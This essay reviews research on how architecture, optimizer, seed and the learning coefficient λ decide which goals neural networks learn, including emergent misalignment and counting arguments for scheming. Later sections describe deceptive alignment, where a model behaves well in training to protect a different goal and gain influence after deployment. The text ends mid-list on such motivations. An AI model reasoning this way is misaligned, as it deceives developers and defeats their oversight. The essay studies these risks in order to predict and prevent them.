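Recurrent networks such as the LSTM read a text one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward. When Li and colleagues trained LSTMs on the bracket task, every one rejected more than 60% of the probe strings. The transformers' rejection rates instead had a peak near zero and a smaller one near 90%. Since the data were the same, the architecture must have caused the difference.

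Which architecture extends rules best depends on the language being learned. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, 2024) trained five architectures on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules, with five seeds. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. A prompt that starts with a breaks the first rule, but a model can still complete the string so that it has an even number of a's. LSTMs did so in 86% of cases, a newer architecture called Mamba in 59%, and transformers in 45%. Transformers did best on languages with more complex grammars.

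The three architectures had nearly identical test losses on this language, between 0.274 and 0.277. But they also differed on ordinary prompts, where they kept the number of a's even in 93%, 63% and 39% of cases. Part of the gap on unusual prompts therefore reflects a difference in skill that was already present on the training distribution but not visible in the average loss per symbol. The transformers' results had a standard deviation of 46 points around their mean of 45%, so some runs nearly always kept the rule and others almost never did.

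### Learning features one at a time or all at once

The optimizer can affect which features a network relies on by changing the order in which it learns them. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, work this out for Muon, the optimizer that Cortesi and colleagues compared with Adam. Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix G can be split into

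G = U S Vᵀ,

where the columns of V are perpendicular input patterns, the columns of U are the output patterns that go with them, and S lists the strength of each pair. These strengths are the singular values. Gradient descent moves along each pair in proportion to its strength. Muon replaces all the nonzero strengths with 1, so it moves equally far along every pair.

The consequences are easiest to follow in a two-layer linear network. Suppose the data contain a feature of strength s, and let σ be the strength the network has learned so far. This σ is the product of one factor in each layer. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so both grow slowly while they are small. If the two factors start equal, gradient descent with small steps gives

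dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

At first σ grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the strongest feature grows large long before the others. Under spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, each factor grows at a constant speed regardless of the feature's strength, which gives σ = min(t², s).

Suppose two features have final strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.0001. Under gradient descent, the weaker feature has reached only 0.4% of its final strength when the stronger one has reached 99%. Under the simplified Muon, starting from zero, both reach a strength of 1 at the same time, when the weaker feature is complete and the stronger one is a quarter done. This difference can affect the final network when either feature alone would be enough to fit the data, because the feature learned first removes most of the error that would have driven the network to learn the other.

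Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They then tested the networks on images of one digit with the pixel for another. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small batches, followed the digit more often, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. A simple classifier could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but differed in which one they relied on more.

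The researchers compared the optimizers by the highest accuracy each network reached, at any point in training, on images without the added pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. The theory explains this reversal. SGD first learns the stronger feature, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright, while Muon learns both together in either case. Brightness thus acts like the choice of units in the two-weight model. In practice, a developer could use this measure only with images that lack the pixel, which would require already knowing about the shortcut.

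These results leave open whether λ could distinguish the networks. Reading one pixel probably constrains fewer weights than recognizing a digit, which would give a network that used only the pixel a smaller λ. But both networks contain both features, and if the balance between the features can shift along a flat direction, λ could be nearly the same for both networks.

### Unseen combinations

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input sources and seven outputs. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the network had to map each number to the same target vector regardless of the source or output. Each source had its own encoder and each output its own decoder, with one shared hidden layer between them. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs. The network could learn one common code for the four numbers,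 which would work for all pairs, or memorize each trained pair separately.

SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the trained pairs perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the 35 unseen combinations. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of routes through the hidden layer. Each trained pair that uses a code strengthens it, so under gradient descent a code shared by many pairs grows exponentially faster than one used by only a few. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage because it sets all singular values of the gradient to 1.

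This looks like a bias that training loss does not measure but λ probably would. The hidden layer trained with SGD had an approximate rank of 4, meaning it used only four independent directions. The other hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. In linear networks, a lower-rank solution usually leaves more ways to change the weights without changing the outputs, so its λ should be smaller. Linear networks would be a good place to check this, since theorists know the true λ for some of them.

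A similar experiment with a small transformer gave more fragile results. The researchers trained the model to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. With SGD it did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, and with Muon it did poorly. The pattern held when they left out a different step or used more attention heads. But the model generalized with neither optimizer when they added layer normalization or the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers, or when they replaced squared error with the usual loss for language models. It also failed to generalize with Adam in the original setup. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about large language models, which developers rarely train with SGD because it is unstable at that scale.

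### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

*Evil Spectra* (2026) tested how the optimizer affects emergent misalignment in larger models. Jason, who ran most of the experiments, describes the results in a post. The main comparison covered 128 combinations of four sizes of the open model Qwen3, four optimizers, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes. The rate of misaligned answers differed by a factor of seven between optimizers. Muon preserved alignment best, while Lion, which uses only the signs of averaged gradients, preserved it worst.

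The size and family of the model mattered much less. In a comparison of 12 models with 270 million to 235 billion weights, those with more than 1 billion all had roughly the same rate of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reported a sharper divide between models, but this may partly result from their significance test.

Runs with a lower training loss were more misaligned, so part of the optimizer effect could be that some optimizers fit the data better. Jason therefore compared the optimizers at equal training loss and still found substantial differences. Learning rate and batch size, however, seemed to matter only through the final loss. The post does not give the number of seeds or the spread between them, so the factor of seven cannot be compared with the variation between seeds. But each optimizer appears in 32 combinations, so chance differences between single runs should largely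 average out.

The proposed mechanism again involves singular values. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small added matrix, the adapter, alongside each weight matrix it targets. Adam and Lion concentrated the adapter's strength in a handful of directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers added a penalty on uneven strengths. With Adam and Lion, the penalty restored much of the alignment while barely increasing training loss. With Adam, it completely eliminated the misalignment from insecure code.

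Two results don't fit this explanation. Even with the penalty, models trained with Lion remained much more misaligned than those trained with Muon. SGD produced the most concentrated adapters, but the penalty made its models worse. The SGD runs also ended at far higher losses, which makes them hard to compare with the rest.

Together with the results on unseen combinations, these results suggest that the same property of Muon can help or hurt. If spreading the updates makes a network less likely to find one pattern that covers many cases, it hurts when that pattern is a common code for four numbers and helps when it is a general tendency to give harmful answers. The post connects the result to earlier findings that the broadly misaligned solution is easier to learn. It doesn't report learning coefficients (λ), but an adapter that uses few directions might well have a smaller λ, in which case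 the bias would be visible in the training data. Either way, anyone can compute the adapter's singular values from its weights, without probe inputs.

### Equal error, different predictions

Cortesi and colleagues' experiment on stock volatility most clearly compares the effects of optimizer and seed. They trained four architectures with three optimizers each, using 13 seeds per combination. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they could not distinguish the average errors in 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations. They then trained networks with the same initial weights and data order, changing only the optimizer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with either optimizer. The exception was again the transformer with Adam and Muon. Relative to the typical forecast error, the predictions differed by 5% to 17%, but the errors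 differed by less than 0.7%.

Such differences can change decisions. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort stocks into portfolios by expected volatility. Two feed-forward networks produced portfolios with nearly the same return for their risk, but one network's portfolios required replacing 16.3% of their holdings each day and the other's 10.5%. This calculation included data from the networks' training period.

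They also tested whether the networks had settled at a minimum of the loss by continuing to train one feed-forward network, originally trained with SGD, at a tenth of the learning rate. The curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction rose from about 29 to 85, and the loss kept falling. So the original learning rate had kept the network in a flatter region, short of a minimum. Since λ describes the neighborhood of a minimum, it applies to such a network only approximately. An estimate of λ might still reflect part of this effect, because Lau and colleagues found that estimates fell when they raised the learning rate.

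Pascanu and colleagues distinguish between the functions an architecture can represent and those that training can reach, and argue that the latter depend partly on the optimizer. In one illustration, they trained three small networks from identical starting weights, one with SGD, one with a version of Adam, and one with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Each network learned three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Over ten runs, the networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than the others did, and their hidden layers used fewer dimensions.

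That last result shows how much an optimizer's bias can depend on the task. Without its running averages, Shampoo takes exactly the same step as spectral gradient descent, which produced the higher rank in the experiment with seven sources. The digit experiment isn't a clean case of equal loss, though, because the earlier versions were no longer in the training data when the network learned the later ones.

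Pascanu and colleagues also consider the objection that a developer could build any such bias into the architecture instead of the optimizer, and they accept that the two are often interchangeable. For example, a developer who wants most weights to end near zero can replace each weight θ with a square φ², as in one version of the two-weight model, so that small weights hardly move. Alternatively, the developer can keep θ and make the optimizer multiply each step by the size of the weight. Training will follow the same path if the steps are small.

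The learning coefficient λ differs between these two versions. If the best value of a weight is zero, the loss near it might be θ² in the version with the modified optimizer, which gives λ = 1/2. The same loss is φ⁴ in the version with squares, which gives λ = 1/4. So a bias can change λ when the developer builds it into the architecture, but not when the same bias comes from the optimizer.

### A preference for low degree

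Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that several architectures share a bias toward low-degree functions. They trained networks on inputs that are each +1 or −1, and left some combinations out of training. Any function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one product. Suppose the correct output is x₁x₂ and training never includes the case where both are −1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 then fits all the training data and has degree 1 instead of 2. For the missing case it gives −3, but the correct answer is +1.

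The researchers proved that some simple networks learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. One is the random-features model, which has a hidden layer with fixed random weights and trains only the output weights. With d inputs, a product of k inputs appears in each hidden unit with a squared coefficient of order d^(−k). Building such a product requires trained weights whose squared length is at least of order d^k, so higher-degree products need larger weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, so it learns a lower-degree substitute wherever the training data allow one.

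In this model, λ does not reflect the bias. The output is a linear function of the trained weights, so with squared error all perfect fits lie on a single flat surface and have the same λ, as in the two-weight model. This argument does not apply to transformers. In three test cases, averaged over ten runs, Abbe and colleagues found that transformers also learned functions very close to the lowest-degree one. Some other networks matched it less closely, and very large learning rates weakened the preference. No one appears to have checked whether these solutions also have the smallest λ.

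A preference for low-degree functions can explain a common failure. Suppose a network is trained to multiply all its inputs together, but every training example has at most r inputs equal to −1. Some function of degree r or less always fits these examples, and a network with this preference will learn it. The network will then fail on examples with more −1s, whatever the random seed.

The preference for low-degree functions depends on how the inputs are encoded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) extended the analysis to inputs that can take more than two values in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*. The random-features model still learns a function of the lowest degree if the encoding spaces the values evenly around a circle in the complex plane, but it may not if the inputs are ordinary numbers.

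In one experiment, the correct output was always 1, and the input x₁ was also always 1 during training. A model could therefore learn to output the constant 1, to copy x₁, or to mix the two. What it learned depended on the nonlinear function in the hidden layer.

| Function in the hidden layer | Learned constant | Learned weight on x₁ | Output when x₁ = −1 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
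| ReLU | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The reported margins of error were below 0.02, so chance had almost no effect on the results. The scale of the fixed random weights also mattered. When Pushkin and colleagues made them much smaller, the model with (1 + z)² learned a constant of 0.997 and did not use x₁. For each of these models, all perfect fits again have the same λ, so a developer could not tell from the training loss or λ how much the model relied on x₁.

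They also trained a transformer to compute x₁x₂ for inputs of −1, 0 or 1, using only examples in which at least one of the two was 1. Again x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the training data, but the transformer came very close to learning

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that the transformer's preference for low degree does not extend beyond inputs with two values. On all nine possible pairs of inputs, however, this polynomial equals the smaller of the two numbers. The transformer may still have preferred a simple rule, "take the smaller one", which happens to look complicated as a polynomial. Anyone who had measured complexity by degree would have predicted the wrong function.

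## Whether complexity on the training data still predicts the outcome

The learning coefficient λ cannot measure what a network does off-distribution, but it may correlate with that behavior, as may other quantities a developer can measure on the training data. Two solutions might differ in how large a weight change they require, how well they withstand small disturbances, or how much of weight space they occupy. If training reliably favored either high or low values of one of these quantities, a developer could predict the learned goal without probe inputs.

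### Narrow and broad misalignment

A model that becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, an example of emergent misalignment, could instead have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training leads to the broad solution rather than the narrow one.

They first had to produce the narrow solution, which was difficult. In early runs, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not help. When one example in six was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned, and with fewer bad examples it learned neither behavior well. They succeeded by penalizing the KL divergence between the model's predictions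 before and after fine-tuning, measured on questions from other subjects. With this penalty, a model could give bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions while giving no misaligned answers to the general ones.

The researchers then compared pairs of solutions, trained with and without the penalty, each a small addition to one layer of the model. To measure efficiency, they rescaled each addition to a range of sizes and recorded the training loss. The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller size. To measure stability, they replaced the learned weights x with

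x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise perpendicular to x and ε sets its share. At every ε, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow models turned into broadly misaligned ones.

So measurements on the training data did pick out the solution that training favors. But the two solutions have different losses. Without the penalty, moving to the broad solution lowers the loss, so gradient descent would go there even if it had no preference among equally good solutions. The narrow solution may have a higher loss because a narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and even rare mistakes can add a lot to the loss. Suppose a broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on 97% of the medical questions, but only 0.01 on the 3% that it misclassifies as non-medical. The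 narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.92, but so is its average loss, at 0.19 compared with 0.11 for the broad model.

Soligo and colleagues also did not measure λ, and their tests could miss or misestimate it. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, but moving w the same distance from zero raises the second loss a hundred times as much. The size of the weights, like weight decay, relates to the prior rather than to λ. The experiment shows that the training data can contain information about which solution the network will learn, but the useful measure may not be λ.

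### Other forecasts for fine-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. Training loss alone predicted much of the misalignment, and runs with a lower loss generally gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. On 320 questions, the correlation between loss and harmlessness was 0.75. When a run was more harmless than one with a higher loss, the gap was at most about 2 points out of 100. On 200 everyday questions, the largest such gap was about 4 points.

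However, these runs may have been too similar to test the idea. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate produced almost the same loss curves, and Zhang and colleagues note that all the runs may have ended at the same minimum. Changing the optimizer seems to produce solutions that are further apart, since the study that found a sevenfold difference in misalignment between optimizers still found substantial differences at equal loss.

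Researchers can also make a forecast from the model before it is fine-tuned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's internal activations on 822 chat prompts and measured how far each lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The size of the correlation depends partly on their choice to average the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and report the layer with the best correlation. The method also requires the probe prompts, but not the fine-tuned model.

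The same experiments cast doubt on how general the broad solution is. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. With the same content, examples written as requests for advice also caused significantly more misalignment than examples written as code. Form mattered in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) too, where a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. A stability ranking measured on one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

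### Changing λ to change the rule

Wang and Murfet tested λ more directly on the bracket task. They looked for strings that would change λ more for one rule (counting or nesting) than for the other. They then added such strings to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

The "almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject them, so they are not direct evidence for either. Adding them to the training data raised λ in models that check nesting but barely changed it in models that count. The free-energy formula implies that fewer new models should learn nesting as a result. Models trained on the original data rejected an average of 31% of the probe strings, which the nesting rule rejects and the counting rule accepts. Models trained on the new data rejected an average of 0.4%, and all 100 of them counted.

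The "almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind and tend to close brackets before opening them. Wang and Murfet expected these strings to raise λ in the models that count brackets, but λ fell in all the models. It fell most in those that check nesting, so the difference in λ still shifted in favor of nesting. The average share of rejected probe strings rose to 50%.

This is the best evidence so far that λ can help predict off-distribution behavior. Both changes went in the direction λ predicted, and the two rules classify the added strings alike. But to choose those strings, the researchers needed models known to follow each rule, which they had identified with probe strings. The added strings may also have affected training in ways unrelated to λ. Because the comparison varied only the data, it does not show whether another optimizer would have produced different shares at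 the same λ.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network quickly memorizes its training examples but starts to do well on held-out ones only much later. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime, such as 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out sums climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. They interpret this as the network moving from a memorizing region with a large λ to a generalizing region with a smaller one.

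Their exact formulas do not establish that order. For a prime p and K hidden units, λ is at most ½pK for the memorizing solution and ½K(3p − 1) for a typical generalizing one. These values are not really comparable, because the formula for the memorizing solution treats the first layer as fixed. This matters because with p = 53 and K = 1,024 they come to 27,136 and 80,896, which would make the generalizing solution seem more complex. A trained network may also use fewer than K distinct units, which would lower its λ. The case for the order therefore depends on the estimates from trained networks.

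Ordinary held-out sums can distinguish the two solutions, so the experiment used no off-distribution probes, and it did not involve goals. But it shows that an estimate made only from training examples can track a change that does not show up in training accuracy. Levine considers it a central open question whether λ also predicts which solution gradient descent selects.

### The corner or the cheese

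*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing goals. It extended Watanabe's theory to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible play. The agent is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid by the shortest path. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the training levels and could be anywhere in the other 60%. Agents typically went through three stages, and λ rose sharply at each transition as regret fell.

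| Behavior | Mean λ over 25 seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

An agent whose training stopped in the middle stage would therefore have had a proxy goal. But when the researchers raised the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.98 to 0.99, agents skipped that stage and went from random moves to seeking the cheese.

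The theory gives a formula for when a Bayesian learner should give up the simpler policy. If seeking the cheese lowers regret by δG and raises λ by δλ, the posterior switches after n episodes, where

n / log n = δλ / δG.

With the measured difference in λ of about 203, the learner switches after roughly 250,000 episodes if the regret gap is 0.01, and after 3 million if it is 0.001. If the cheese is always in the corner, the gap is zero and the learner never switches. This fits an earlier finding that agents trained only on levels with the cheese in the corner go there even when the cheese is elsewhere.

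But Elliott and colleagues estimated λ on the mixed levels, where the two goals earn different rewards. λ depends on the training distribution, so its values, and perhaps their order, could change when the cheese is always in the corner and both goals earn the same reward. They also examined what each agent would do in all 14,520 possible states, which identifies its goal well. But the cheese could be anywhere in most training levels, so these states were within the training distribution.

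An agent's λ also changes without any change in its goal. In every run, λ gradually fell during the last stage while the agent kept going straight to the cheese. In a follow-up on the same game, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), Elliott and colleagues found that several measures of complexity fell together during this stage. So one agent may have a smaller λ than another because it trained for longer.

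### Drawing weights at random

λ is only the exponent in the law for the volume of nearly optimal weights. The full volume could also distinguish goals that have the same λ, as it does in the two-weight model.

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds each kind of solution about as often as someone would by drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that relative volume is the main factor, besides loss, in determining which networks gradient descent produces. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, training ends in the class of solutions with the largest total volume. A class with many small regions can have more total volume than a class with one large region, so measuring the volume around one trained network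 is not enough to compare classes.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces the hypothesis to Huang and colleagues, who suggested in 2020 that solutions that generalize poorly occupy comparatively small regions of weight space. Mingard and colleagues built on this in 2021, arguing that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling under strong assumptions such as infinitely wide networks. Chiang and colleagues then proposed the volume hypothesis for practical networks. Later tests gave conflicting results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until they fitted every training example, and the resulting networks did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent. This method is feasible only for tiny datasets, and theirs had at most 32 examples. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used techniques from molecular physics to estimate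 volumes on larger datasets. In many of their models, most of the well-fitting weights, measured by volume, performed about as well as those found by gradient descent, or better.

Pakman and colleagues tested whether the size of the dataset explains the disagreement. They used image classifiers in which every weight is +1 or −1, and estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. With about 76,000 weights in the smallest network, nobody could count these settings directly. Instead, a random walk flips a few weights at a time and moves from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

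min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

based on the current estimates of g. Each visit to a pair raises the estimate for that pair, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are right up to a common factor. Over three architectures, two datasets and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew.

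This suggests that the optimizer's own bias matters most when data are scarce. When goals fit the training data equally well, data that could decide between them are always scarce. Even a million levels with the coin at the right-hand end contain no evidence that the goal is the coin rather than the right-hand end. The convergence that Pakman and colleagues found on ordinary test images may therefore not extend to goals. Researchers could check this with the same method by having Q count the probe levels on which a network goes for the coin. They could then estimate the share of well-fitting weights that produce each goal and compare it with the outcomes of actual training runs.

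### Simplicity of the function

Simplicity can also be a property of the function a network computes, whatever weights produce it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) calls a function k-sparse if it depends on at most k of its n input features. The paper illustrates this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. But predicting "green" requires only knowing that the stone is an emerald, while predicting "grue" also requires knowing the date, so a preference for sparse functions favors "green".

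They prove that, with high probability, about

(d + k log n) / ε

training examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for every k-sparse function that fits them to have an error of at most ε on a new distribution. Here d measures how flexible the functions are on any k features. The new distribution must match the training distribution on all the features that either the learned function or the correct one uses. The other features may change in any way.

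The theorem does not cover the coin game, because the correct function uses the coin's position, which is the feature that changes. A preference for sparsity might even favor the proxy, since an agent can go right without using the coin's position. In the two-weight model, relying only on the coin and relying only on the wall each take one feature, so sparsity favors neither. Gradient descent also may not find a sparse solution, since it ends with weight on both features when both weights start at zero.

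Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that counts dimensions of the input space instead of features, so the result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Every zero-loss solution of the two-weight model uses exactly one dimension, so the solutions are still equally sparse. Sparsity is more useful for ruling out contrived goals, such as "get the coin unless the top-left pixel is yellow", which add a condition that isn't needed to fit the training data.

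### The missing experiment

No one appears to have tested whether λ predicts which of two goals a network learns when the goals tie in training. The cheese game would be a good setting, because both goals are known and the networks are small enough to train hundreds of times. The cheese would be in the corner in every training level, and the experiment would have five steps:

1. Produce reference agents for each goal. Training on corner levels yields agents that seek the corner, and training with the cheese everywhere yields agents that seek the cheese. Then train both kinds on corner levels until their regret matches, and check that they have kept their goals. If λ differs by 200, a regret gap of 0.003 is enough to outweigh it at a million episodes, so the match has to be close.
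2. Estimate λ on the corner levels for many agents of each kind, at several points in training and several loss tolerances. Use the results to forecast which goal new agents will learn.
3. Train 100 new agents from random weights with each of several optimizers, such as SGD, Adam and Muon, until they reach the same regret.
4. Move the cheese away from the corner and score every agent on both goals.
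5. Change the training levels so that λ shifts for one goal while the goals still tie, as Wang and Murfet did with bracket strings, and repeat the training.

If λ decides which goal agents learn, most agents should learn the goal with the smaller λ under every optimizer, and the share learning each goal should change when λ changes. If optimizers have a hidden bias, these shares will differ between optimizers even among agents with the same regret and λ. If the seed decides, all the optimizers will produce a similar mixture of goals, and changing λ will not affect it. With 100 agents per optimizer, the standard error of a share near 50% is 5 percentage points, so a difference of 20 points between two optimizers would be hard to attribute to chance.

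λ could also fail as a forecast but still work as a test of finished agents. Suppose Adam produced agents that seek the corner, Muon produced agents that seek the cheese, and the cheese-seekers always had the larger λ. A developer could not have predicted the goal from λ before choosing an optimizer, but could identify it afterwards without moving the cheese. This would work only if the developer had already thought of both goals and had reference agents for each.

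## What each answer implies for predicting scheming

The best-known argument for expecting scheming relies on counting the goals that could lead to it. How strongly this count supports that expectation depends on how training selects among goals that earn the same reward.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* sets the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, such as doing the task or pleasing the grader.
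2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the training episode, because good behavior in training serves all such goals as a means to later influence.
3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than possible non-schemers with high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 assumes that behaving well helps the schemer, for example by keeping training from changing its goal. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

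The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. An inductive bias toward Y would be such a reason, so the argument has force only to the extent that we don't know of such a bias.

### A count needs a measure

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the counting argument because the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. An image classifier with ten possible labels could label 1,000 new images in 10^1000 ways, all compatible with a perfect score on the training set. Only one of these labelings is entirely correct, and one picked at random would get about 10% of the images right. Trained networks do far better, so training does not pick evenly from the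 functions that fit the training data.

Counting the goals that earn full reward does not by itself give a probability of scheming. There are infinitely many possible goals, so a probability requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns each set of goals a share of the total. Even in a finite example where one non-scheming goal and 999 scheming goals all earn full reward, the probability of scheming depends on the share assigned to each goal.

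| Rule for assigning shares | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 1,000 goals | 99.9% |
| Equal shares for "schemer" and "non-schemer" | 50% |
| Half the share for each extra bit of description, scheming goals 10 bits longer | 49% |
| The same, scheming goals 15 bits longer | 3% |

Nothing about the goals themselves favors one row over another. This is why Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to possibilities we cannot tell apart, because its answer changes with how we divide up the possibilities. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot that training could fill with one goal as easily as another.

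Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the overfitting argument is wrong to count functions. If we count programs or settings of the weights instead, simple functions get a larger share because more settings compute them, and we no longer predict overfitting. We may still predict scheming, depending on how simply a network can implement a schemer. I think Hubinger is right about what to count, but he concedes that the number of possible goals doesn't determine whether scheming is likely.

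Another reply is that hindsight makes the overfitting example look stronger than it is. Researchers worked for decades to find architectures and training methods that generalize, and someone who knew none of them would have been right to expect overfitting. Nobody has yet found equivalent methods for preventing scheming. This reply defends Carlsmith's looser version of the counting argument as a reason for caution, but it doesn't provide a probability of scheming.

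### What takes the place of the prior

If the seed decides which goal a network learns, the measure is the distribution of learned goals across seeds. That distribution need not be uniform over every goal we can imagine. In the two-weight model, for example, the split between coin and wall depended heavily on the size of the starting weights. Someone who holds the chance view therefore still has to find the measure, either by retraining with different seeds or from a theory of the training recipe.

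On the bias view, predictions should rest on facts about the training setup, such as the units of the inputs, the optimizer, and the model from which reinforcement learning starts. Countless goals fit the original coin game, including absurd ones with exceptions for unseen levels, yet the agents went right under several seeds. Knowing what the network learns easily would have helped predict this, whereas the number of other available goals would have been no help.

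If complexity decides, the counting argument applies again, but it counts settings of the weights instead of goals. Suppose each of the 999 scheming goals has a learning coefficient λ that is larger by 1 than that of the non-scheming goal. With a million training examples and equal lower-order terms, a Bayesian learner becomes a schemer with a probability of about 0.1%. If λ is smaller by 1 instead, scheming is practically certain. No one has measured λ for a schemer and a non-schemer with the same training loss, so the sign of the difference is a guess for now.

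### Hubinger's two scenarios

Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that the case for expecting scheming differs depending on how path-dependent training is. "Deceptive alignment" is Hubinger's term for a model behaving as its developers want to protect a different goal.

With high path dependence, the order of learning matters. A model probably picks up rough proxy goals early, since these already earn some reward, and comes to understand its own training later. If its goal is still changing at that point, training may replace the proxy with something like "do what the developers want". If the goal is already fixed and concerns outcomes far enough in the future, the model has a reason to behave in the way training rewards. Gradient descent then puts little pressure on the goal, because the model's behavior already scores well. To forecast the outcome, we would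 need to know whether the goal becomes fixed before the model understands its training.

If path dependence is low, the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter, and training finds whichever kind of model its inductive bias favors. Hubinger compares three kinds. The first has the intended goal written into it in full, which may take a long description. The second has a pointer to the intended goal in its knowledge of the world, and the pointer has to be accurate. The third is deceptive, and can have any simple long-term goal and work out how to behave from what it knows about training. A bias toward simplicity would favor the deceptive model, but a bias toward fast computation would count against it, because it has to work out how to behave well each time.

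Hubinger considered deceptive alignment likely under both high and low path dependence, but the two scenarios require different evidence and different remedies. Under high path dependence, a developer could inspect the model midway through training, or delay its learning about its own training until its goal has improved. Under low path dependence, this timing would make little difference, and the developer would have to change which goals training favors. In Brown and Young's small agents, the order of the training stages had only a small effect overall.

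### Motivations that reward cannot separate

The behavioral selection model is a 2025 framework that starts from reinforcement learning. It characterizes each motivation a model might have by how much the resulting actions would cause training to strengthen that motivation, and by how likely the motivation was to arise in the first place.

Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. At least three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

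- The agent may seek reward itself, or something very close to it.
- It may scheme. A competent agent with a long-term goal needs influence after deployment, and has to score well to get it.
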